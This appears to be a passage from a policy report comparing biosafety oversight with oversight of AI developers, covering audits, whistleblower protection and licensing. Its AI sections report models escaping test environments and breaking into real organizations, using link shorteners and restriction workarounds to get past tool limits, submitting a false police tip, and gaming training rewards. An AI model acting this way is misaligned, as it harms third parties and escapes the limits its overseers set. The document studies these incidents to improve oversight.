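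Hammond told Congress in October 2007 that about 400 facilities and 15,000 people were then handling biological weapons agents, many of them new to the work. He also pointed out that the government wanted IBCs to oversee this research locally, although the IBC system was based on guidelines for genetic engineering at institutions with NIH grants. Some of the research involved neither genetic engineering nor an institution with NIH grants. At Texas A&M, the legal duty to report fell on an official the university had designated for that purpose, so a committee could in principle do its job well and still not hear about an infection.

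### A late report from EcoHealth Alliance

NIH funded the disputed WIV1 coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology through a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed some of the money to the institute. NIH didn't send the project for the federal review of dangerous pathogen research, but it added a stopping condition in 2016. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, the researchers had to stop at once and send the data to NIH and the Wuhan institute's IBC.

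This looks like a good condition because it is specific and measurable, but NIH depended on the grantee to report when the limit had been passed. The inspector general of the US health department, who audits NIH, reported in January 2023 that EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year had been due in September 2019 and arrived in August 2021. NIH didn't follow up until almost two years after the due date. NIH concluded only from this late report that one experiment had exceeded the growth limit.

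EcoHealth disputed this. It said that it had given NIH the relevant data in a 2018 report, and that NIH's computer system had locked it out when it tried to file the later one. If EcoHealth is right about the 2018 data, NIH had the warning and missed it, which is little better. Either way, an overdue report should have been easy to notice, because that required only someone to track due dates, not inspectors or virologists.

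The second recipient named in the condition, the Wuhan IBC, is even harder to assess. Foreign institutions with NIH funding must have a committee, and the grant proposals mentioned one at Wuhan. Undark could not establish what role it played or whether it had ever met, and an NIH spokesperson didn't answer when asked whether it had been registered.

### What Anthropic found in its own logs

AI developers have a big advantage over laboratories because a computer can record everything a model does, without relying on anyone to remember an accident or admit to it. Someone still has to read the record, though, and at Anthropic some of it went unread for months.

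On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records of hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfigured environment at Irregular, an outside testing company, was connected to the internet.

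Anthropic acted quickly once it began searching. It stopped all its hacking tests on the first day, identified the three incidents on the second, and began notifying the affected organizations on July 27. But the earliest incident dated from April, and the two organizations Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything. Unlike a laboratory infection, which makes somebody ill, a break-in like this may go unnoticed unless someone carefully searches the logs.

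The first search also missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious.

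Less serious cases turned up that autumn. On October 9 the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which sorts them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

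Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It described the real-world impact of the cases as minimal.

The case that drew the most attention was a false tip about a murder, which the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny describes in *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things or submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. On July 18 it reached a page about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia and wrote that it recalled seeing someone near the scene who matched the description, though the page contained no description.

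According to the police department, Anthropic discovered this on September 28 and told the police on October 7. The company took 72 days to notice and another nine to report. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Most of it passed before Anthropic noticed, but the last nine days are harder to excuse than they look. Anthropic said it had waited for its technical review to finish, though a short preliminary warning would have let the police find and discard the tip. In July, the company had begun notifying victims of much more complicated incidents within three days of identifying them.

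The false tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website had already marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. But the police didn't know about it until Anthropic called, so a more convincing tip might have sent detectives after the wrong person before then.

Anthropic deserves credit for looking for incidents and publishing what it found. Bot Mutiny cites press reports that Google's Gemini model got into three companies' websites during a test in May, and that Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. That is closer to what happened at Texas A&M, where disclosure followed an outsider's questions.

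### Suspension and re-review at an AI company

Anthropic has also suspended work and reviewed it again, in a process similar to that of Virginia Tech's committee. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how, in April, the company stopped for about a month all changes to its production RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practices. Too many of them rewarded cheating or were broken, and the company was making new ones faster than it could vet them. Staff flagged more than 10 percent of those in use, and each needed a fix and a new certification before it could return to a training run.

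In February the company had thrown away three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model learned to game its rewards. After the July discoveries it paused higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. These costly decisions are better evidence that a developer can interrupt training when it finds a fault than any written policy would be.

The same account also describes gaps in the checks. Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Human reviewers also dismissed some valid warnings about training environments as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

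### What the internal reviewers knew

Anthropic gives exact dates for when its staff searched, stopped the tests and notified the victims, but its July and August accounts don't mention the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Press coverage of the October cases doesn't show when any of them heard about the false tip. The public record doesn't show what Anthropic's internal reviewers knew or when they knew it. It also doesn't show whether anyone told OpenAI's safety committee about the failures before the Hugging Face attack.

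In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether anyone inside or outside the company had warned it of the risk of such an incident. The remedy depends on the answer. Anthropic needed better checks if nobody had noticed that the test environments were connected to the internet, but if someone had noticed and tried unsuccessfully to raise the problem, it needed a better way for warnings to reach the people who could act on them.

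An outside tester produced a clearer record. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, and reported on August 4 that the model had taken unauthorized actions affecting real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs. The institute was wrong to leave the connection open and has since changed its practice, but the public didn't have to wait for the developer to decide whether to disclose the incident.

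### The European Commission's questions

The European Commission's AI Office responded to the summer's break-ins by sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

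The Commission went further than NIH usually did, because it asked about the companies' controls in general and didn't wait for a complaint about each incident. In *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Stanciuc (2026) reported on December 6 that the Commission was still assessing the replies. Formal investigations could open that month. For now, nobody outside the Commission and the companies knows whether the replies cover what internal reviewers were told.

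The Commission may have the power to ask about these incidents but not to punish them. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers them. The models were being tested when they broke into somebody else's computers, and the Act exempts some testing before a model goes on the market. That exemption made sense for harmless experiments but is poorly suited to break-ins. Texas A&M could not have argued that its infections were exempt because the research was unfinished.

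### An auditor who reports to the board

Internal audit is one way to find problems that nobody has noticed. Internal auditors work for a company but report directly to its board, and they check whether its controls are effective. Listed companies and banks have had them for decades. Gomez and colleagues propose internal audit for frontier developers and distinguish three levels at which an auditor could work. The last column of the table applies their scheme to the incidents of 2026.

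| Level | What the auditor examines | How quickly the findings go out of date | What an audit could have asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, reliability of safeguards | Quickly | Do models stop when a target turns out to be real? |
| System | Containment, access, logs, monitoring | More slowly | Are the test environments really offline, and does anyone read the logs? |
| Governance | Who decides, who must be told, who can override | Slowest | Does news of an incident reach the reviewers and the board? |

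Developers already pay for a good deal of testing at the first level. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about company-wide controls or governance, although governance audits are the cheapest of the three and interfere least with releases. A system audit would have been the most useful here. An auditor who tried to reach the internet from inside Irregular's environment in February would have succeeded, and that finding might have prevented the three incidents reported in July.

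Auditors could also estimate how often the company's own reviewers wrongly dismiss warnings. NIH never had a comparable figure for any IBC. Suppose staff have dismissed 1,000 automated warnings as false alarms, and an auditor rechecks a random 100 and finds that eight were valid. Probably about 80 of the 1,000 were valid, and the board learns that the reviewers are letting problems through.

The pace of model releases makes auditing difficult. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would happen only once for about every three releases. They discuss quarterly and continuous audits, which cost more and take engineers' time away from fixing problems. Auditors would also need access to some of a developer's most valuable secrets. They favor having a chief auditor on the developer's staff who brings in outside specialists and controls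 what each of them sees.

Independence is the more serious problem. The auditor is still an employee, and in a company run by its founders the board may not want bad news. At OpenAI, the foundation board meant to supervise the company consists almost entirely of the company's own directors. A company can also ignore an audit report, because the EU's code of practice requires only that the board or its equivalent receive the results. A developer could improve on this fairly easily by letting only the board dismiss the chief auditor, and by publishing how many of the auditor's findings remain open after 90 days.

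### Protecting employees who report

An audit is less useful when people already know about a problem and keep quiet. At Texas A&M, several people knew about the infection for a year. At OpenAI, staff saw agents exchanging messages on an improvised board in May 2026, about two months before the Hugging Face attack became public. Employees in that position need someone to report to and some confidence that they will keep their jobs afterwards.

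Staff at US universities already have some legal protection when they report dangers. A federal law forbids organizations with federal grants or contracts from punishing employees who tell certain officials or managers about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety connected with that funding. Employees of AI developers can't rely on this law if their work has no federal funding.

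California's SB 53 fills part of the gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief directors and officers at least once a quarter. Since August 2, 2026, European Union law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation.

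Apart from violations of SB 53 itself, the Californian protection covers only specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. An engineer who found that a test environment was online would have had trouble showing that this met the standard, and one who found a false tip on a police website could not have done so. A company most needs to hear about small faults like these, because it can fix them before anything worse happens. Biosafety rules are more sensible, since a technician is supposed to report a needlestick whether or not anyone falls ill.

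The law also barely covers disclosures to outside evaluators or journalists. The three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had been working with independent investigators, and SB 53 probably would not protect such contacts. Contracts can also discourage people from speaking out. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later revealed Microsoft's tests in India, refused to sign although he expected it to cost him most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the terms after the press reported them.

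If nobody had seen the Philadelphia tip before September 28, as Anthropic's account suggests, protection for employees could not have shortened the delay, though better monitoring or an audit might have. At Texas A&M, protection for employees might have helped, but more inspections would have added little because the university already knew about the diagnosis. A developer can't know in advance which kind of failure it will face, so it needs both an auditor and a protected channel for employees, and reports from both should go to someone who can stop the work.

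## Adding a review outside the institution

Auditors and protected channels can get bad news to the people in charge, but those people still work for the institution that wants the research done. Since the 1970s, US cities and federal agencies have tried several ways of giving outsiders a say over hazardous biology. The table compares four of them.

| Outside check | Who sends the work for review | Who decides | What force the decision has |
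|---|---|---|---|
| City boards in Cambridge and Boston | The laboratory, when it applies for permission | City officials or a city committee | Local law, whoever pays for the work |
| Federal Select Agent Program | The laboratory, before it acquires a listed pathogen or toxin | Federal regulators | Federal law, with inspections and suspensions |
| 2017 review of enhanced pandemic pathogens | The agency that may fund the work | The same agency, after advice from a federal group | A condition of federal health funding |
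| Policy of July 2026 | The investigator, by signed attestation | The funding agency, after advice from a single national body | Loss of federal funding for up to five years |

### City boards

In the summer of 1976, while Harvard was planning a laboratory for riskier recombinant DNA experiments, the Cambridge city council asked for a three-month pause and appointed a board of residents, none of whom did this kind of research, to study the question. After months of hearings, the board recommended in January 1977 that the work go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. The council passed an ordinance the following month.

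Opponents of Senator Kennedy's bill worried that year about giving laypeople too much authority. The Cambridge residents could have recommended a ban and chose not to, which is some evidence against that worry. Many biotechnology companies also moved to the city afterwards. Harvard and MIT were probably the main attraction, but the ordinance evidently didn't keep the companies away.

Three laboratory workers at Boston University caught tularemia, a bacterial disease, in 2004, and the public didn't hear about it until January 2005. The Boston Public Health Commission responded with rules that require high-containment laboratories to get its permission. The university's BSL-4 laboratory received final city approval in December 2017, about nine years after the building was finished, although lawsuits and federal safety studies caused much of that delay.

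The same commission approved the university's hybrid coronavirus experiment, so a second approval from outside did not prevent that dispute. A city board makes most sense for accidents, because the neighbors would be the first to fall ill. It has no power beyond the city limits, and most cities can't keep specialists on call. The people at risk from an AI training run aren't concentrated near the data center, so there is little reason for a town to review it.

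### The Federal Select Agent Program

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which has the strongest legal powers of the four. A laboratory must register before it possesses, uses or transfers any pathogen or toxin on a federal list, so registration works much like a license. According to GAO's 2023 audit, the laboratory must state which agents it will keep, in which rooms, and what it will do with them. It also writes safety and security plans, which inspectors review, and its researchers undergo background checks.

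The program also reviews requests to conduct certain restricted experiments with listed agents, such as making one resistant to a useful drug. Its annual report gives the number of these requests it approved and denied, which is more than most biosafety committees have published about their decisions.

This was the only federal program GAO examined that covered privately funded institutions, and it covered only listed agents. A private laboratory that altered an unlisted virus could operate without any federal health official knowing it existed. White House officials couldn't tell the auditors how much research on enhanced pandemic pathogens was privately funded. GAO had recommended in 2009 that one federal body periodically evaluate all the country's high-containment laboratories, but the White House disagreed.

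The list can fall behind the research. In April 2021 an official at one institution voluntarily told the CDC about planned work that could enhance the COVID-19 virus. The CDC responded that November by adding hybrids of that virus and the original SARS virus to the list. If the official had said nothing, the laboratory could presumably have gone ahead without breaking the program's rules. The Boston hybrid combined two strains of the COVID-19 virus and contained no material from the original SARS virus, so the program did not cover it even after the change.

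Adding the COVID-19 virus itself would have closed that gap, but the CDC decided that it would do more harm than good. Clinics would have had to report every patient sample that contained the virus. Only registered laboratories with background-checked researchers could have manipulated it, which would have slowed work on treatments. The law lets the government exempt people responding to a public health emergency, but only for 30 days, with one 30-day extension. GAO pointed out this limit more than two years into the pandemic.

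The choice was therefore between regulating nearly everyone who handled the virus and regulating nobody. A longer exemption for diagnosis and treatment would have let the CDC oversee the riskiest experiments without interfering with hospitals. GAO recommended that the government assess the problem and ask Congress for new powers if necessary, and the Department of Health and Human Services agreed.

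### The 2017 review

In the review the department set up in 2017, the funding agency first decided whether a proposal was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a group within the department, which applied eight criteria. These included whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question equally well, and whether the laboratory had shown it could do the work safely. The group then made a nonbinding recommendation to the funding agency.

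By September 2022 the group had reviewed only three projects, all on influenza and all referred by a single NIH institute. Two had won funding in 2013 and stopped during the 2014 pause, and the group approved them in 2018. NIH funded the third after the researchers switched to methods that did not involve an enhanced pathogen. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) put the total at four by July 2025. Three of the four became acceptable after changes, and the other received no funding.

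So the review seems to have been reasonably demanding with the projects it saw. GAO also found that NIH had added the conditions the group wanted to the two bird flu grants, so the lack of binding power apparently did little harm in those cases. A bigger weakness was that the group could review only what a funding agency chose to send it.

The agencies had no standard for making that choice. GAO's main finding in 2023 was that nobody had defined "reasonably anticipated". One expert told the auditors that the phrase could mean more likely than not to some people and certain to others. Suppose researchers think an experiment has a 20 percent chance of making a deadly flu virus spread more easily. Under either reading, they would not have to send it for review, although most people would want somebody to review an experiment with that chance of creating a pandemic virus.

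Officials disagreed about whether this was a problem. Officials at the department and the CDC accepted that the wording was open to interpretation and said more clarity would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were clear enough. But NIH's infectious disease institute, which had referred all three projects, had instructed its staff in its own written guidance to err on the side of inclusion.

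The disputed coronavirus work in Wuhan shows how much the review depended on its definitions. NIH told GAO that the EcoHealth Alliance proposal fell outside the review because the new bat coronaviruses had not been shown to infect humans and so did not count as potential pandemic pathogens. NIH also said that nobody expected the experiments to make the viruses more harmful or transmissible in people. Both judgments may have been defensible at the time, but NIH made them alone, about work it wanted to fund, and the outside group existed to provide a second opinion on such questions.

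The department also kept its reviewers' identities and qualifications secret, so GAO couldn't tell whether the group had the right expertise. The group's chair said this protected members' privacy, and officials reported that staff had faced threats over their supposed involvement in gain-of-function research. GAO accepted that concern, but thought the department could describe the reviewers' expertise and explain how they applied the criteria without endangering anyone.

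### What had changed by 2026

GAO reported in January 2026 that, by December 2025, the department had still not defined the phrase or explained its reviews as GAO had recommended. The recommendation for a single body to evaluate high-containment laboratories also remained open.

The new report found that the department's agencies had procedures for assessing and reducing risk in pathogen research, but shared the results mostly with other parts of the government. In December 2024, for example, they sent a White House adviser a report on their dual-use projects and the safeguards for each, but published no equivalent. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration said they didn't publish such information because nobody required them to. CDC officials supported publishing some totals, including the number of projects that agencies had turned down because of the risk.

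Those totals would be useful. NIH told GAO that from late 2017 to mid-2024 it supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents covered by the dual-use policies. Only four projects went to the department for the 2017 review. Most work with a listed agent doesn't enhance anything, so the difference doesn't prove that NIH missed projects. But outsiders can't tell whether four was the right number. People at far more than four institutions thought their workplaces did such experiments, according to the 2024 survey of biosafety staff.

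Federal departments usually act on GAO's recommendations about the safety and security of pathogen research, and had carried out 49 of the 58 it made over the previous decade, or about 84 percent. The recommendations on the 2017 review may have stalled because the policy behind it was being rewritten for much of that time. In 2023 the department told GAO that it was waiting for an advisory board's evaluation, and in the 2026 report it said it would ensure transparency once a new policy was in place.

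The rewriting left researchers unsure which rules applied. A replacement policy from May 2024 was about to take effect when, on May 5, 2025, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. Two months later, the Congressional Research Service (2025) wrote that it was unclear whether the older policies still applied in the meantime. The new policy came out on July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

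### The policy of July 2026, step by step

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven effects. These effects closely follow the seven in the 2014 dual-use policy, but the new policy applies them to any harmful biological agent instead of a list of 15. It also bans funding for mirror organisms, which are hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that ordinary life uses.

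Research that only might have one of these effects is "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research. The government can fund it, after the following steps:

1. Before applying for money, the principal investigator decides whether the project falls into either category and signs an attestation. The institution attests that the investigator got this right, and a designated official certifies that the application is truthful.
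2. If the project might qualify, the investigator and the institutional review entity (IRE) write a first analysis of its risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the attestations for proposals it is seriously considering and looks for dangerous projects that the institution missed.
4. For a potentially dangerous project, the investigator and the IRE write a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk. The plan has to include any changes needed to keep the experiment out of the banned category.
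5. A single national review body studies these documents and makes a recommendation, within 90 days where practicable. The funding agency then decides.
6. If the project goes ahead, the IRE evaluates it at least once a year. An investigator who finds that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and notify the agency within 24 hours.

This process is more complete than the one it replaced. Investigators must take a written position on every proposal, so a decision that a project needs no review leaves a record that somebody can check. The new body must report publicly on its recommendations every year. The policy also partly addresses GAO's complaint about vague wording, because it defines the "potential" for an outcome as a "non-trivial likelihood" as judged by relevant experts. The flu experiment with a 20 percent chance of success would clearly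 qualify, but one with a 1 percent chance might not. The policy also doesn't define the "substantial risk" that separates banned research from research that can go to review.

The IRE's role is harder to defend. It must have at least five members with expertise in the life sciences, and the institution must ensure that none has a conflict of interest in the research under review. But the IRE writes the risk assessment "in conjunction with" the investigator, who wants the project approved, and helps write the safety plan that it will later evaluate every year. A member who has spent weeks drafting a plan with a colleague will find it awkward to call the plan inadequate, even with no stake in the grant.

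Cooperation has advantages, because the investigator knows the experiment best and an IRE that helps early can change a risky design before anyone becomes attached to it. The national body also provides a second review, but it will work from a document that the investigator and the IRE have already agreed on, so it may never learn what they disagreed about. The policy could require the IRE to add a page of its own that the investigator doesn't edit, much as OpenAI's proposed review of training runs calls for a dissent report from another team.

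The national body is also less independent than its official name, the "independent third-party review body", suggests. The funding agencies set it up, government officials can sit on it, and it can only make recommendations. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would create an independent board with the power to approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk research.

### Objections and delays

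Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on risky pathogen research, said the policy's possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

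CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the broad categories would impede the response to future outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, welcomed the effort to hold other countries to US standards, but would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training than prohibit research. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) describes similar fears about preparedness.

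Experts disagree about how much useful research a ban would prevent. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report said that gain-of-function research of concern had advanced knowledge of pathogens, and seven said that it could pose safety and security risks. The eight split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments. Eight people are not a representative sample, and GAO chose some of them for their differing views, but the split suggests that a review body will have more trouble agreeing on benefits than on risks.

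The critics' best evidence comes from the projects that NIH has already stopped. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis kills a great many people, but it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is an unlikely source of a sudden pandemic. Some of the paused work is on antibodies and is not directly connected with altering a pathogen. A rule that covers every agent catches dangers that a list would miss, along with a lot of work that people drawing up a list would have deliberately left out.

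These researchers can't get a decision until agencies have issued their guidance and the national review body is in place. Until then, the flagged projects stay paused, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from July 28. The policy gave the agencies 90 days to create the body and 120 days to write the guidance, so the deadlines were October 18 and November 17, 2026. However, another passage in the policy allows 180 days for the guidance. It is unclear whether the agencies met either deadline. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own IREs.

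A temporary pause has become open-ended for a laboratory that may have done nothing dangerous, because the reviewer that would approve its work doesn't exist yet. A government that required outside approval of AI training runs before it had hired the reviewers would face the same problem. It could avoid this by letting runs proceed under interim conditions until the review body was ready, though some dangerous runs might then go ahead.

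### What an audit of one in four would catch

Most investigators will attest that their project is not dangerous, and most will be right. To catch those who are wrong, the policy lets the national body "randomly review and audit up to 25%" of these negative attestations each year.

If auditors select the full 25 percent of attestations, a single false one has a 75 percent chance of escaping selection, so an investigator who files only one will probably get away with it. If an institution files ten false attestations and the auditors select each one independently, the chance that all ten escape is 0.75^10, or about 6 percent, so the audit is much better at catching repeated lying than an isolated lie.

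These are the most favorable figures. An auditor who selects a false attestation may not recognize that it is false. If auditors recognize 60 percent of the false attestations they select, each one has a 15 percent chance of being caught, and the chance that all ten escape rises to about 0.20. The words "may" and "up to" in the policy also allow the body to audit fewer attestations. If it audits only 5 percent and its auditors catch every false one they select, all ten escape with a probability of about 0.60.

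The workload will push the audit rate down. If agencies consider 20,000 life science proposals in a year and nearly all carry negative attestations, auditing at the full rate of about one in four means about 5,000 reviews. The same body must also give its advice on the difficult projects within 90 days. It could get more from fewer audits by concentrating on laboratories that work with dangerous pathogens, because most reviews in a purely random sample would go to projects with little potential for harm.

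The penalties make up for some of this. An investigator or institution that makes a false statement can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. A 25 percent chance of losing five years of grants should frighten most scientists, even those who expect to avoid it. But declaring a possible danger brings extra paperwork and months of waiting, so even honest investigators will be somewhat tempted to decide that a borderline project isn't dangerous.

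The policy also requires grant recipients to agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, which allows private citizens to sue over fraud on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. A laboratory technician who knows that an attestation is false might therefore have a financial reason to report it. That could expose more false attestations than random audits do, because an audit has to happen to select the right file.

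Auditing is much easier for a frontier AI developer's largest training runs, because there are few of them. If a developer did six in a year, an auditor who picked a quarter of them would review one or two, and a single run that the company had wrongly cleared would have about a 0.75 probability of going unreviewed. Reviewing all six would take only four or five more reviews and reduce that probability to zero. Random audits are a compromise for a government with thousands of projects to watch, and they are unnecessary for large training runs.

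Time would be a bigger constraint than numbers. If each review took 90 days and the reviewers did one at a time, six reviews would take 540 days. The reviewers would have to do several reviews at once, or follow the company's preparations closely enough to finish soon after each safety case was ready. Evaluators who already work inside a developer could do this more easily than a panel that first sees the documents when the company submits them.

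Sampling would still be useful for smaller work. A developer may do hundreds of fine-tuning runs and limited experiments a year, too many for reviewers to study. Reviewers could examine every run above a certain size or with certain features, then check a random portion of the rest to see whether staff were classifying them honestly. They would have to draw that sample from the company's computing records, not the safety team's own list.

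### Outside checks on AI developers

Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already test frontier models by agreement with the developers, sometimes before release. They can find faults that a company missed and publish their findings, as the British institute did in its report on Claude Mythos 5, but they can't order a company to stop.

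In this respect AI institutes resemble the 2017 review, but the group that reviewed pandemic pathogens advised a funding agency that could refuse to pay, while an AI institute advises the company that wants to release the model. The company decides what to submit and how to respond to the findings, so the arrangement depends on its goodwill. The European Commission has stronger powers over models on the market, but companies don't need its approval before training.

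In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed something closer to a regulator. His outline for legislation would require frontier developers to assess their risks and submit to outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. After building a much stronger model, a developer would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

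The power to block training is the most significant item, since no outside body in the United States now has to approve a run. The 90-day waiting period would also matter because it would take up most of the usual gap between major models, although a company could presumably continue other research in the meantime. But a wait improves safety only if somebody uses the time well. Pathogen researchers spent months in 2026 waiting for a review body to be created, and that wait produced no information about whether their experiments were dangerous.

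Amodei leads a company that these rules would govern, and large companies can often afford regulation better than small ones. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, and it is a reason to examine exactly which companies the rules would cover. A rule that applied only to the few companies with the largest training runs would put the cost on Anthropic and its main rivals and spare most start-ups.

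Anthropic had been privately circulating a more cautious bill in Congress, which Politico published on October 16, 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a license, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic replied that it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

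The standard for blocking a model deserves at least as much attention as the wording on state laws. Suppose outside testers find that a model can break out of its test environment, but can't show that a catastrophe is about to happen. Under the October bill, the government would probably lose in court and the company could carry on. Under rules like those for select agents, the company would need the regulator's permission first, so it would have to show that its containment worked. The evidence about a new model is usually unclear, and the outcome then depends on which side has to prove its case.

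If developers could choose their own evaluators, they could avoid the strictest ones, just as a clinic can shop around among commercial biosafety committees. Licensing evaluators would at least let the government remove one who approved everything. But few people can assess a frontier model well, and a slow licensing process could leave too few evaluators to do the work.

### From select agents to AI licenses

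The first argument for licensing AI developers on the model of the Federal Select Agent Program is that they don't depend on government grants. NIH's leverage comes from its grants, and a threat to withdraw them would hardly worry an AI company that takes in billions of dollars from customers. Some pathogen research is also done without NIH money, and GAO found that only the select agent rules, which have the force of law, applied to any of this research.

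The program has also used its power, as when the CDC suspended Texas A&M's select agent research. The university couldn't continue that research while it argued its case. A regulator with the same authority over AI could have made a developer suspend hacking tests after the first break-in, without waiting for the company to decide.

The main difficulty for AI is deciding what to put on the list. *Brucella* is the same bacterium in every laboratory, and an inspector can look for it in a freezer. Each AI model is new, and its dangerous abilities may not show up until after training. A list based on training computation would go out of date, and one based on demonstrated abilities would come too late to cover the run that produced them.

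The rule for restricted experiments suggests a way to avoid some of these problems. A registered laboratory can do much of its work with a listed agent without further approval, but it needs specific approval for a few kinds of experiment. A licensed AI developer could likewise start most training runs without permission and seek approval only for a short list of types, such as training the successor to a model that had already crossed a critical threshold, or giving a model in training access to the open internet. The company would know before starting a run whether it needed approval, and the regulator would have few applications to review.

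A license would also need an emergency exemption. If a newly discovered software flaw threatened hospitals, defenders might need a restricted model that day. The 60-day limit in the select agent law shows what can go wrong when legislators assume that every emergency will be short. The exemption could cover a specific use, last as long as the emergency, and require the user to keep records. This would let a regulator respond while keeping its oversight of everything else.

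Somebody would have to keep the list of restricted runs current. The CDC learned about the SARS hybrids because one official chose to tell it, and it then took seven months to regulate them. At the recent pace, developers would release about two major models in that time.

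## What the biosafety record predicts for AI developers

Biosafety committees often worked badly, and it is tempting to predict that AI companies' committees will too. That prediction depends on three premises:

1. IBCs had certain features. Institutions chose their own reviewers, researchers decided what to submit, outsiders seldom saw the records, and NIH did not audit.
2. These features caused the committees' failings, such as unreviewed projects, missing minutes and long stretches without a meeting.
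3. Internal review committees at AI developers have the same features.

There is good evidence of what IBCs were like, but it is less certain that their features caused their failings, or that AI committees resemble IBCs in the ways that matter. The argument would also matter much less if the failings had done no harm.

### What a clean safety record can show

In the three decades after Congress left the NIH Guidelines in place, no recombinant DNA experiment produced a new epidemic pathogen. Defenders of internal review can fairly argue that if relatively inactive committees were good enough for genetic engineering, they might be good enough for AI.

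In its 1987 report, GAO described the safety record as exemplary but warned that it did not necessarily reflect how well committees had applied the Guidelines. Many scientists believed that recombinant DNA techniques posed little risk compared with hazardous chemicals or infectious diseases. Much of the work was also exempt from review. The exempt work stayed safe without the committees' help, but NIH had exempted it because it already looked safe.

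A simple calculation shows why we can conclude so little from the record. Suppose a university has done this research for 30 years without a disaster, and an inspector initially considers three explanations equally likely.

| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of a clean record if true | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work, good review | 33% | 95% | 45% |
| Low-hazard work, poor review | 33% | 95% | 45% |
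| Dangerous work, poor review | 33% | 20% | 10% |

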